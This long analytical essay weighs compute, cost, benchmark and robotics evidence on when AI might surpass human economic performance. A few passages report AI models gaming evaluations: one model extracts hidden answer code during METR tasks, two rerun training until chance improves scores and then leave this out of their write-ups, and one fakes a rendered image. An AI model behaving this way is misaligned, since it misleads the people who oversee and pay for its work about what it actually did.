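To keep up fourfold growth after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, even with better chips. If investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $128 trillion in 2034, more than the world now produces in a year. Growth in spending has to slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

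The supply of researchers is similarly limited. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in early 2025. If it kept growing tenfold every four years, it would have 3 million by 2037. If discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, steady progress needs an ever larger workforce, and only so many people have the talent for it.

Some forecasters conclude that either AI will surpass human economic performance soon or progress will slow. The chance of a breakthrough in any given year is highest while computing power and staff are growing fastest, which is now. By the early 2030s, either AI will earn enough money and do enough of the research to sustain that growth, or the growth will slow and any remaining breakthroughs will take longer.

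If growth in computing fell from fourfold a year to 1.4-fold, a thousandfold increase would take about 20.5 years instead of 5. Growth would be roughly 1.4-fold if budgets rose 8% a year and chips kept giving 30% more computing for the money each year. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same computing, so an equivalent gain would arrive sooner in both cases.

| Yearly growth in computing | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to a thousandfold gain |
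|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 5.0 |
| 1.4 | None | 20.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1.4 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 10.3 |

In the fourth row, algorithms keep improving threefold a year after growth in computing has slowed, which is doubtful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale accounted for 2,700-fold of that gain, and all other changes for only about 2.6-fold. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. The last row, in which both kinds of progress slow together, is therefore more plausible.

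The energy limit could lengthen the wait further. If chips' energy efficiency keeps improving 1.28-fold a year until 2030, only about 29-fold of the 207-fold gain will be left. Even with all of that remaining gain, a thousandfold increase in all AI computing after 2030 would need about 35 times as much power. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that data centers could need 156 gigawatts in 2030, and 35 times that is more than eleven times the average output of US power stations in 2023. Developers could cut energy use by up to a factor of 16 by moving from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic where lower precision is good enough, or they might adopt a new kind of chip.

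This is a good argument that progress will be slow if AI has not surpassed people by the early 2030s, but it is no evidence that AI never will. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because companies with constant budgets could still add chips every year, the chips would keep improving, and they could still train new models on the computing they had. Nobody knows whether AI needs another thousandfold increase. There is also no visible slowdown yet, at least at the leading companies. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

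### Will AI always cost more than people?

Even with plenty of power and chips, a machine that does a job as well as a person fails the HLMI and FAOL tests if it costs more. TechSpot's *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs* (2026) reports Hanke's argument that businesses won't replace everybody with AI because it would cost them more than people do. He points out that ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, while AI uses power, water and equipment every time it runs.

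He is right that AI differs from software. According to an interview in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, ten times as much use costs roughly ten times as much, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how each new customer adds to Anthropic's computing bill. But an employer who wants ten times as much nursing also has to pay about ten times as much in wages. AI's total bill is enormous partly because people use it so much, so the relevant measure is the cost of a finished piece of work.

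By a rough calculation, an AI system would cost much less than a person on long tasks. Suppose it writes ten million tokens, including its private reasoning, to finish a task that takes a person eight hours at $50 an hour. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the energy for one token of output as 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours, so the task takes 1 to 20 kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents to $2 of electricity. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 costs about ten times as much to buy as to power for five years, which adds another $1 to $20. The total is far below the worker's $400, even if buildings, staff, reading the input and profit multiply it several times.

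Failed attempts can reverse that result. Suppose the provider charges $60 per attempt, half the attempts fail, and a person spends an hour checking each one, which costs $50. The employer then pays for two attempts on average, at $110 each, or $220 in total. If the provider charges $200 per attempt, the total rises to $500, and the human worker is cheaper. Raising the success rate to nine in ten would cut that total to $278. Better reliability can therefore make AI cheaper than a person even when the price of running it stays the same.

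Prices have also fallen fast. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Part of the decline came from sellers cutting their prices and developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run, which can't continue indefinitely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes a much smaller decline, 3.2-fold a year, to better algorithms, though it bases this estimate on two benchmarks and a small set of models.

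Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and others reply to Hanke that such gains will keep bringing costs down, according to TechSpot. The arithmetic can be checked without relying on Huang, who sells the chips. If AI did some job at ten times a worker's cost today, and its cost fell 3.2-fold a year, it would match the worker's cost in two years. If the only progress were chips that give 30% more for the money each year, it would take about nine. Hanke's claim could be true of a particular job this year, but he doesn't identify a permanent minimum cost for AI, only resources that AI can learn to use more sparingly.

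*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020, but that the prices of flagship models show almost no steady decline. Models that reason at length cost 31.5 times as much on average as those that don't. The philosopher Toby Ord expects the cost of using top models to rise, because he thinks developers will increasingly have to get better results by letting models think for longer, and customers pay for that on every task. Epoch AI replies that harder tasks do take more steps, but that the cost of any given ability falls quickly once a model has it.

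Both can be right, since Ord describes the newest abilities and Epoch AI describes older ones. An employer who always needs the best model may see no savings for years, but if last year's model could already do the work, the price will fall sharply. We can't use these trends to estimate when machines will become cheaper than people for work that no model can yet do at any price.

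## How well does AI do paid work now?

AI now matches professionals on many short office tasks, but it still fails at most of the complete projects that clients pay freelancers for. Its record at paid work is also evidence about whether a fundamental barrier exists. If one does, scores for some kinds of work should eventually stop rising, however much effort developers put in.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

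OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations, from software engineers to nurses, in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals compare AI-generated reports with reports by other professionals and choose the better one, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. For example, investment bankers judged surveys of the competitors in last-mile delivery. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, says GDPval has 1,320 tasks, written with people who average 14 years' experience. The work includes slides, diagrams and spreadsheets.

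In the first results, from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, GPT-5 38.8% and the older GPT-4o 12.4%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals about 71% of the time. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which ranks models against one another and so can't show how a model's work compares with a person's. Claude Opus 4.8 led that ranking in June 2026.

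The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is much harder. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real freelance projects that took professionals over 6,000 hours in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their total value at $144,000, so the average project took about 25 hours and cost $600. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and a project counts as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good.

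When the index was released in late 2025, the best AI agent automated 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 automated 15.8% (38 of 240), compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the increase may come from better test conditions. The testers gave these models more than thirty professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticized each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other two models.

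Customers can often see the failures. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version looked far better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. The picture should have been rendered from the 3D model, but that model was a malformed block without textures.

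At these success rates, AI isn't clearly cheaper than the freelancers. If every attempt used its full budget, Fable 5 would cost about $950 per successful project and Opus 4.8 about $600, not counting the time needed to check the failures. A client could pay much less per success by giving AI only the kinds of project it usually gets right, but HLMI and FAOL require machines to do every kind.

GDPval and the RLI also leave out much of what employees do. Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to accompany real usefulness, but note in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A high score would therefore not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including the two models that lead its index of general capability. None met the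 standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Software tasks by length

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate. The length is the time a skilled person needs, however long the model takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays people with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In essence, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

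p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which (t/h)<sup>β</sup> equals 1/4. If β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The success rate matters a great deal to an employer. On the same curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes. This figure is an extrapolation, because METR hasn't measured horizons at 99%. Doing so would take many more very short tasks.

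A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So its errors came largely from particular tasks that it couldn't do, and trying those again would not have helped.

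METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is about sevenfold growth a year. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calculated a faster recent pace. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when training by trial and error would already use a sizable share of developers' computing power and so have less room to grow.

METR's tasks are now too short to test that forecast well, since METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) estimates the model's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours (range 5 to 40) if such attempts count as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The choice of statistical method matters much less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions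 on time horizon results* (2026) found that capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by only 10–15%.

Engineers have given AI much larger jobs than those in METR's tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Jarred Sumner, the creator of the programming toolkit Bun, describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), by the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work, with a team's support, put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. A team of five people who each cost $200,000 a year would have cost $1 million to $2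 million over that time.

These are real products, so the savings are good evidence that AI can do some very large jobs cheaply. But rewriting an existing program suits AI unusually well. The old program shows what the new one has to do, and engineers can check the result by running both. A company that wants a new product has no such program to copy, and may not know what it wants until customers have tried an early version.

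### Can AI do AI research?

The remaining gaps could close sooner if AI takes over the research that improves it. METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its conclusions in November 2026 (quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

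According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI but considered that share very uncertain. People still direct the research and use the models mostly as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

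The two figures can both be right. If AI makes 55% of a company's research work twelve times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the research takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. Even if AI did its part instantly, research would go only about 2.2 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from the work that AI doesn't yet help with.

There are good reasons to be careful with METR's estimate, since the index measures tasks that are easy to check and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying that publication could help others develop AI faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said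 it was hard to know exactly how much.

Epoch AI ran a more demanding test of whether AI could invent a training method by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, with no internet access, to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen.

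Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Two newer models probably had the paper in their training data but still didn't fully solve the task, so part of the difficulty lay in implementing an idea rather than coming up with it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the technique from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but abandoned the attempt after several bad results.

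Other tests show more progress on narrower research problems. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that, in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar contest with a small language model in August 2026. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the others, although every winning ingredient resembled something already in the literature. In a text compression test in Vals AI's *RSI Index*, Fable 5.1's method produced files about 9% larger than those of a leading human-designed program. Fable 5.2 reduced the difference to 0.6%, at a cost of $443.

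Anthropic's speed-up is compatible with the models' failures in Epoch AI's test, because assistants that write code and run experiments can double a laboratory's pace even when its staff still choose what to try.

### Failures that recur

Models do worst on long projects with unclear goals. A team led from Princeton gave AI agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 each to spend on running the models. The human authors reviewed the agents' papers and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But they abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day because of results from poor or artificial data, and spent less than half the money.

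The agents also failed to use criticism. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents' own automated reviews raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. The study was small, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, a manager would worry about an employee who kept refining a failed project after ten rounds of bad reviews.

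Models also judge their own work badly. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its transcript that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. An employer would therefore need someone to check every result.

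Some of these faults are shrinking. On questions it couldn't answer correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer 92% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The Center for AI Safety found that a separate critic agent improved the freelance work, because the agents doing the projects overrated their own output.

Work is much harder to check when its quality is a matter of professional judgment. The center built an AI judge for the RLI and adjusted it until its overall verdict on four older models matched the human judges'. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

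| Model | Projects accepted by people | Projects accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge put the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones. To notice that GPT-5.5 had faked its bathroom picture, for example, the judge would have had to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, and today's agents are weak at using 3D software. Developers who reward a model for satisfying such a judge may teach it to produce work that looks right, whether or not it is, whereas a program that checks proofs is much harder to fool.

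Learning on the job is harder to assess, because most tests start fresh with each task. METR compares its tasks to work given to a new employee or outside contractor who doesn't know the project. People who have spent a year in a job know its code, its clients and the reasons for past decisions. A model can match a contractor on an eight-hour task and still be a poor substitute for an experienced employee. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

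### Do gains in mathematics and code carry over?

In November 2026 the economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that AI could become superhuman in mathematics and programming without becoming much better at other jobs. He used the analogy of a country that could sensibly choose its future leaders from its best mathematics students, because people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things well. But the country would not get rich by training everyone in mathematics and selling their advice, because demand for it is small and mathematical skill doesn't raise productivity enough in other professions.

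If people are clever because they have a few general methods for learning anything, a machine that acquired those methods could quickly learn every job. Hanson bets that clever people mostly have better brains for running the same large library of specific skills that everybody inherits. If so, developers would have to build up a machine's skills field by field. Even if AI rapidly improved itself in mathematics and code, he expects it would take decades to spread through most of the economy. His argument is a reason to expect slow progress, but it gives no reason to think AI will never surpass human economic performance.

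His view fits the unevenness of current models. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed Epoch AI's standard for an employee. On the RLI, models don't succeed less often on projects that take people longer. They take minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a video game as it runs, which a skilled person can do quickly. If a single general ability determined success, we would expect a more regular pattern.

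Hanson also notes that total pay for programmers hasn't noticeably risen, although he thinks it should if AI makes them much more productive. This assumes customers would want a great deal more software when it gets cheaper, which may not be true. A reader replied that companies have had little time to react, because most have not completed a yearly round of reviews and hiring plans since AI agents became clearly useful. The same delay could explain why seven of the twelve economic series in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) showed no evidence of transformation by May. If AI companies' revenue has plateaued, as Hanson claims, it could only have done so recently, because Anthropic's grew about fivefold between November 2025 and May 2026.

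The best evidence on the other side is that AI is also improving outside mathematics and code. METR found similar exponential growth of time horizons in other fields, though from very different levels, and the best score on RLI, whose projects include architecture, audio and animation, rose about sixfold. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning more than stored skill, although developers can train a model on similar games beforehand.

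None of these results separates transfer from direct training. Developers now train models to use office software and design programs, so RLI scores would probably have risen even if skill in mathematics were useless elsewhere. A better experiment would train one model heavily on mathematics, give another the same amount of general training, and compare how many examples each then needs to learn bookkeeping. Until someone does this at scale, I think the evidence favors partial transfer, with a lot of separate work still needed for each field. If so, the cost of that work matters more than whether transfer is perfect, and developers have good reason to pay it for large occupations.

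### Flawed and leaked tests

Landgrebe and Smith dismiss much of the evidence from benchmarks. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the top models scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the problem description or in the tests, some of which rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official answers from memory.

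Leaked answers raise models' scores, while tests that reject correct solutions lower them. The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. If no model could pass those 82 fairly, the highest score a model could fairly earn was about 84%. An observer who saw scores level off around 80% might have thought AI had reached a limit, when flawed problems caused much of the plateau.

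A newer version, SWE-bench Pro, uses private code to reduce leaks. When it was released, leading models scored only about 23% on it, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith accept that part of the difference is because the new problems are longer and harder. They also describe distortions in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

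Their general explanation is Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. This is a strong reason to distrust small differences between models on famous public tests. It is a much weaker reason to distrust results that no one could have leaked, such as the proofs that AI found in 2026, or the rewritten programs, which have to work for their users.

Contamination also gives no reason to dismiss the 84% of RLI projects that Fable 5 didn't complete, or its poor result in Epoch AI's research test, because a leak can raise a model's score but can't explain why it fails. Contamination is a stronger objection to METR's speed-up at Anthropic, because that result relies on benchmark scores and outsiders can't see most of the other evidence.

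### What would a barrier look like?

A plateau in scores would point to a fundamental barrier only if it was below the human standard and developers' effort kept growing. Several different methods would also have to stop improving at about the same level. If only one did, the limit might be specific to that method.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that benchmark scores can show whether AI has hit a limit. A degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature, but a five-point gain on a benchmark can be huge or trivial, depending on which problems the test contains. Lewis argues that scores can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. If scores level off, the reason may therefore have more to do with the test than with AI.

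He is right about the shape of curves, so claims that progress is "exponential" deserve the same caution. But we don't need a scale of intelligence to answer the economic question. We can ask whether new models complete any jobs that older ones couldn't, whether customers accept the work, and what it costs. If new models completed no such jobs for years despite rising effort, that would be a plateau on any scale.

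| Series | Latest result | Direction | Main difficulty in reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 98% | Almost no room left | The test has run out of problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nearly 80% | Little room left | Flawed problems and leaked answers |
| METR's time horizons | 11.3 hours, or over 270 | Rising | Too few long tasks, and cheating |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% | Rising | Larger budgets and better tools |
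| Epoch AI's research test | 15% of the human gain | Only one round so far | A single research problem |

None of these series shows the plateau that a barrier would cause. Two are near the top of their scales, and the two that measure longer or more realistic work are still rising. Models scored low on Epoch AI's research test, but a single round can't show a plateau, and Owen and Bye think models would have done far worse a year earlier.

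METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) provides the best candidate for a disappointing trend. METR examined historical progress on seven optimization problems, including training a small language model quickly, compressing text, computer chess and matrix multiplication. It found no clear acceleration on any of them, even though AI had contributed to progress on two. Over the same period, mathematical discoveries and the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up.

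Steady progress at the old rate is surprising if AI is as useful in research as its developers believe, but it isn't a plateau. Progress on some of these problems could also flatten out because of limits that apply equally to people and machines. For example, the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows at least as fast as n<sup>2</sup>, because a program has to read every entry, so neither people nor AI can push the exponent below 2.

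METR also looked inside Anthropic for signs that algorithms, data or computing were approaching a limit. It found no evidence of a significant limit that would stop progress in the following twelve months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in the conclusion. A twelve-month outlook also cannot rule out later limits. All of these measurements cover work that a person can do at a computer, so they would not reveal a barrier that affected only manual work.

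## Is physical work a lasting barrier?

AI could pass LEAP's test for AGI without robots, but not the HLMI or FAOL tests, which include physical work. A forecaster who predicts when AI will pass LEAP's test therefore still has to estimate when robots will be good and cheap enough to pass the other two.

Physical work is a large part of the economy, though its share depends on the measure. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, report that in 2023, 29.6% of US workers had to use their feet or legs and 34% did no keyboarding. Manual occupations made up 44% of employment but 30% of earnings. These figures miss many people who do skilled mental work in person, such as surgeons and classroom teachers, whose jobs Kording and Marinescu also class as physical. They cite an estimate that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the Covid-19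 pandemic, so 40% couldn't.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This pattern, in which tasks people find easy can be hard for machines and vice versa, is called *Moravec's paradox*. For example, a nurse can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head, which computers have done for decades. But she can guide a frightened patient's wet arm into a sleeve without thinking about it, a task that people still have to do.

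Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning is very recent, so evolution has had far longer to refine the skills that people use without effort. This explanation works well for programs that engineers write by hand, because the engineers have to rediscover what evolution found, but less well for machines that learn. Language is also recent in evolutionary terms, yet computers handled it badly until developers could train them on enormous amounts of text.

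For machines that learn, a shortage of data is probably the better explanation. The web has plenty of text but very few records of how hard a person's fingers press on a cup. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the training data for the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest for robots in simulated homes. Human operators steered the robot through each of 100 activities 200 times, producing about 1,950 hours of recordings, roughly the hours one full-time employee works in a year. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) notes that a robot's size, shape and layout largely determine what it can do, so recordings from one robot can also be hard to reuse on a different one.

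Mistakes are also harder to undo in the physical world. A robot that drops a patient can't discard the attempt and start again, as software can when a proof fails. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), an overview by the group Grid Robotics, lists limited reaction time and irreversible consequences among the constraints that robots face and software mostly doesn't. Training in simulation avoids the damage and has produced robots that walk with great agility, but the skills learned this way tend to work for only one task and one kind of body.

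### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

General-purpose AI models have recently proved good at directing robots. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outperformed specially trained robot controllers on many benchmarks without extra training for the tasks. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) describes a test of 19 tasks on a real two-armed robot. Astra scored 17.5 out of 20 for coping with new objects, compared with 12.5 for π0.5, a controller trained on ten hours of demonstrations per task. On unfamiliar kinds of task, Astra scored 8 out of 20 and π0.5 scored 4. Astra had the advantage of depth cameras. An open model with the same cameras also scored 8 on the unfamiliar tasks, so the gain there didn't depend on having the strongest model.

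Household chores with several steps are much harder for robots than single movements. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) gives the results of one entry in a simulated kitchen test. The robot moved objects from the sink to the counter in 97% of attempts and opened a drawer in 73%, but it failed all 30 attempts at each of two longer chores, fetching toasted bread and arranging tea. Its overall success rate was 23.6%. Much of the difficulty comes from the way failures compound across steps. If a chore has five steps and each succeeds 73% of the time, the whole chore succeeds only about 21% of the time, unless the robot notices its mistakes and tries again.

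Suppose a better robot completed half of the chores it was given in homes it had never seen. A family might accept that success rate for laundry, but it would be far too low for lifting an elderly person out of bed.

Factories are easier for robots because the work repeats. At ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, 15 humanoid robots load parts with a success rate above 98%, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps to learn to hold the parts steadily. Each loading cycle takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. At that pace, a robot with a 98% success rate would fail about every half hour, so somebody has to stay nearby. UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, says its Walker S2 is 30–50% as productive as a human worker and is aiming for 80% by 2027, as Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can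 only work half as fast as humans*.

The best-known Western trial took place at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that a humanoid robot from the American company Figure loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. It did only this for eleven months, while the people around it moved between jobs and dealt with anything unexpected. According to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), its successor arrived at the same plant in June 2026 to sort mixed parts from large containers onto carts. This is a better test because the work is less uniform.

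A machine doesn't have to be shaped like a person to do any of this work, and the definition of HLMI allows any kind of machine. A fixed robotic arm can finish a loading cycle in as little as 10 seconds, faster than ZhaoFeng's skilled workers. But Epoch AI notes that the large majority of industrial robots in use follow a script or a remote operator. These robots outperform people where engineers can make every cycle the same, but work that varies remains a barrier.

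### What an hour of robot work costs

Some robot bodies are already fairly cheap. Bank of America estimates that the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030 (Fortune, 2026). Western companies spend $90,000 to $100,000 on each pilot robot. The Chinese company Unitree sells its small G1 for $13,500, and 1X, a Norwegian startup, rents out a household robot for $499 a month.

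The purchase price matters less than one might expect. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, lasts for 12,000 hours of work, and needs help from a technician who costs $40 an hour. The table shows what an employer would pay for the amount of work a person does in an hour, excluding repairs and electricity.

| Robot's price | Robots per technician | Speed compared with a person | Cost of one human hour's work |
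|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2 | 40% | $71 |
| $50,000 | 2 | 40% | $60 |
| $100,000 | 10 | 40% | $31 |
| $100,000 | 10 | 80% | $15 |

Halving a robot's price saves about $10. Making robots reliable enough for one technician to look after ten of them saves $40, and doubling their speed then halves the remaining cost. So the economic problem is mostly the robots' lack of skill, which better AI could reduce.

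Robot hardware gets cheaper slowly. Kording and Marinescu report that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or only about 5% a year, while the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months. Prices for newer kinds of robot have fallen faster. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, find that Chinese makers of four-legged robots undercut the American pioneer Boston Dynamics by more than 90%.

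On Metaculus, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. The forecast covers only price and the ability to learn, so such a robot could still be too slow and clumsy to replace workers.

### Driverless vehicles

AI has gone further in driving than in any other physical job. By 2 September 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo was serving the public in 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, it announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

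Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020 and took about six more years to reach 14 cities. Driving has the features that make physical work hard for machines, including rare situations, the need for split-second reactions and the risk of fatal mistakes. These difficulties delayed driverless cars well past many early predictions but didn't prevent them.

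This may not extend to other jobs. A car has to avoid touching things, while a nurse, a plumber or a cook has to touch them constantly and with the right force. Roads have shared rules and markings, every trip adds to the fleet's data, and a car that can't interpret a situation can often pull over. A robot halfway through lifting a patient has no equally safe way to stop. Waymo's growth also doesn't establish that its rides cost less to provide than those of human drivers, as the HLMI test would require.

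### Intelligence saturation

Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, an economist, argue that physical work limits what AI can do for the economy even if AI takes over all mental work. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they compare the economy to a baseball batter. A smarter brain helps the batter up to a point, but some balls are out of reach or too fast for any human arm. They call this *intelligence saturation*.

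Their model divides production into a physical part P and an intelligence part I, which covers everything people can do remotely. Total output is

Y = [τP<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − τ)I<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>,

where τ is the weight on physical production and ρ measures how easily one part can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two are *complements*, meaning that a shortage of one limits the value of the other. A restaurant with brilliant recipes and one cook can serve only so many meals. As I grows without limit, I<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks to zero and output approaches τ<sup>1/ρ</sup>P. From then on, only more physical production can raise it.

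If physical production stays fixed and starts with a share s of total income, unlimited intelligence multiplies output by at most s<sup>1/ρ</sup>. The next table uses s = 30%, the share of US earnings in manual occupations, and ρ = −0.67, Kording and Marinescu's baseline.

| Intelligence multiplied by | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| No limit | 6.1 |

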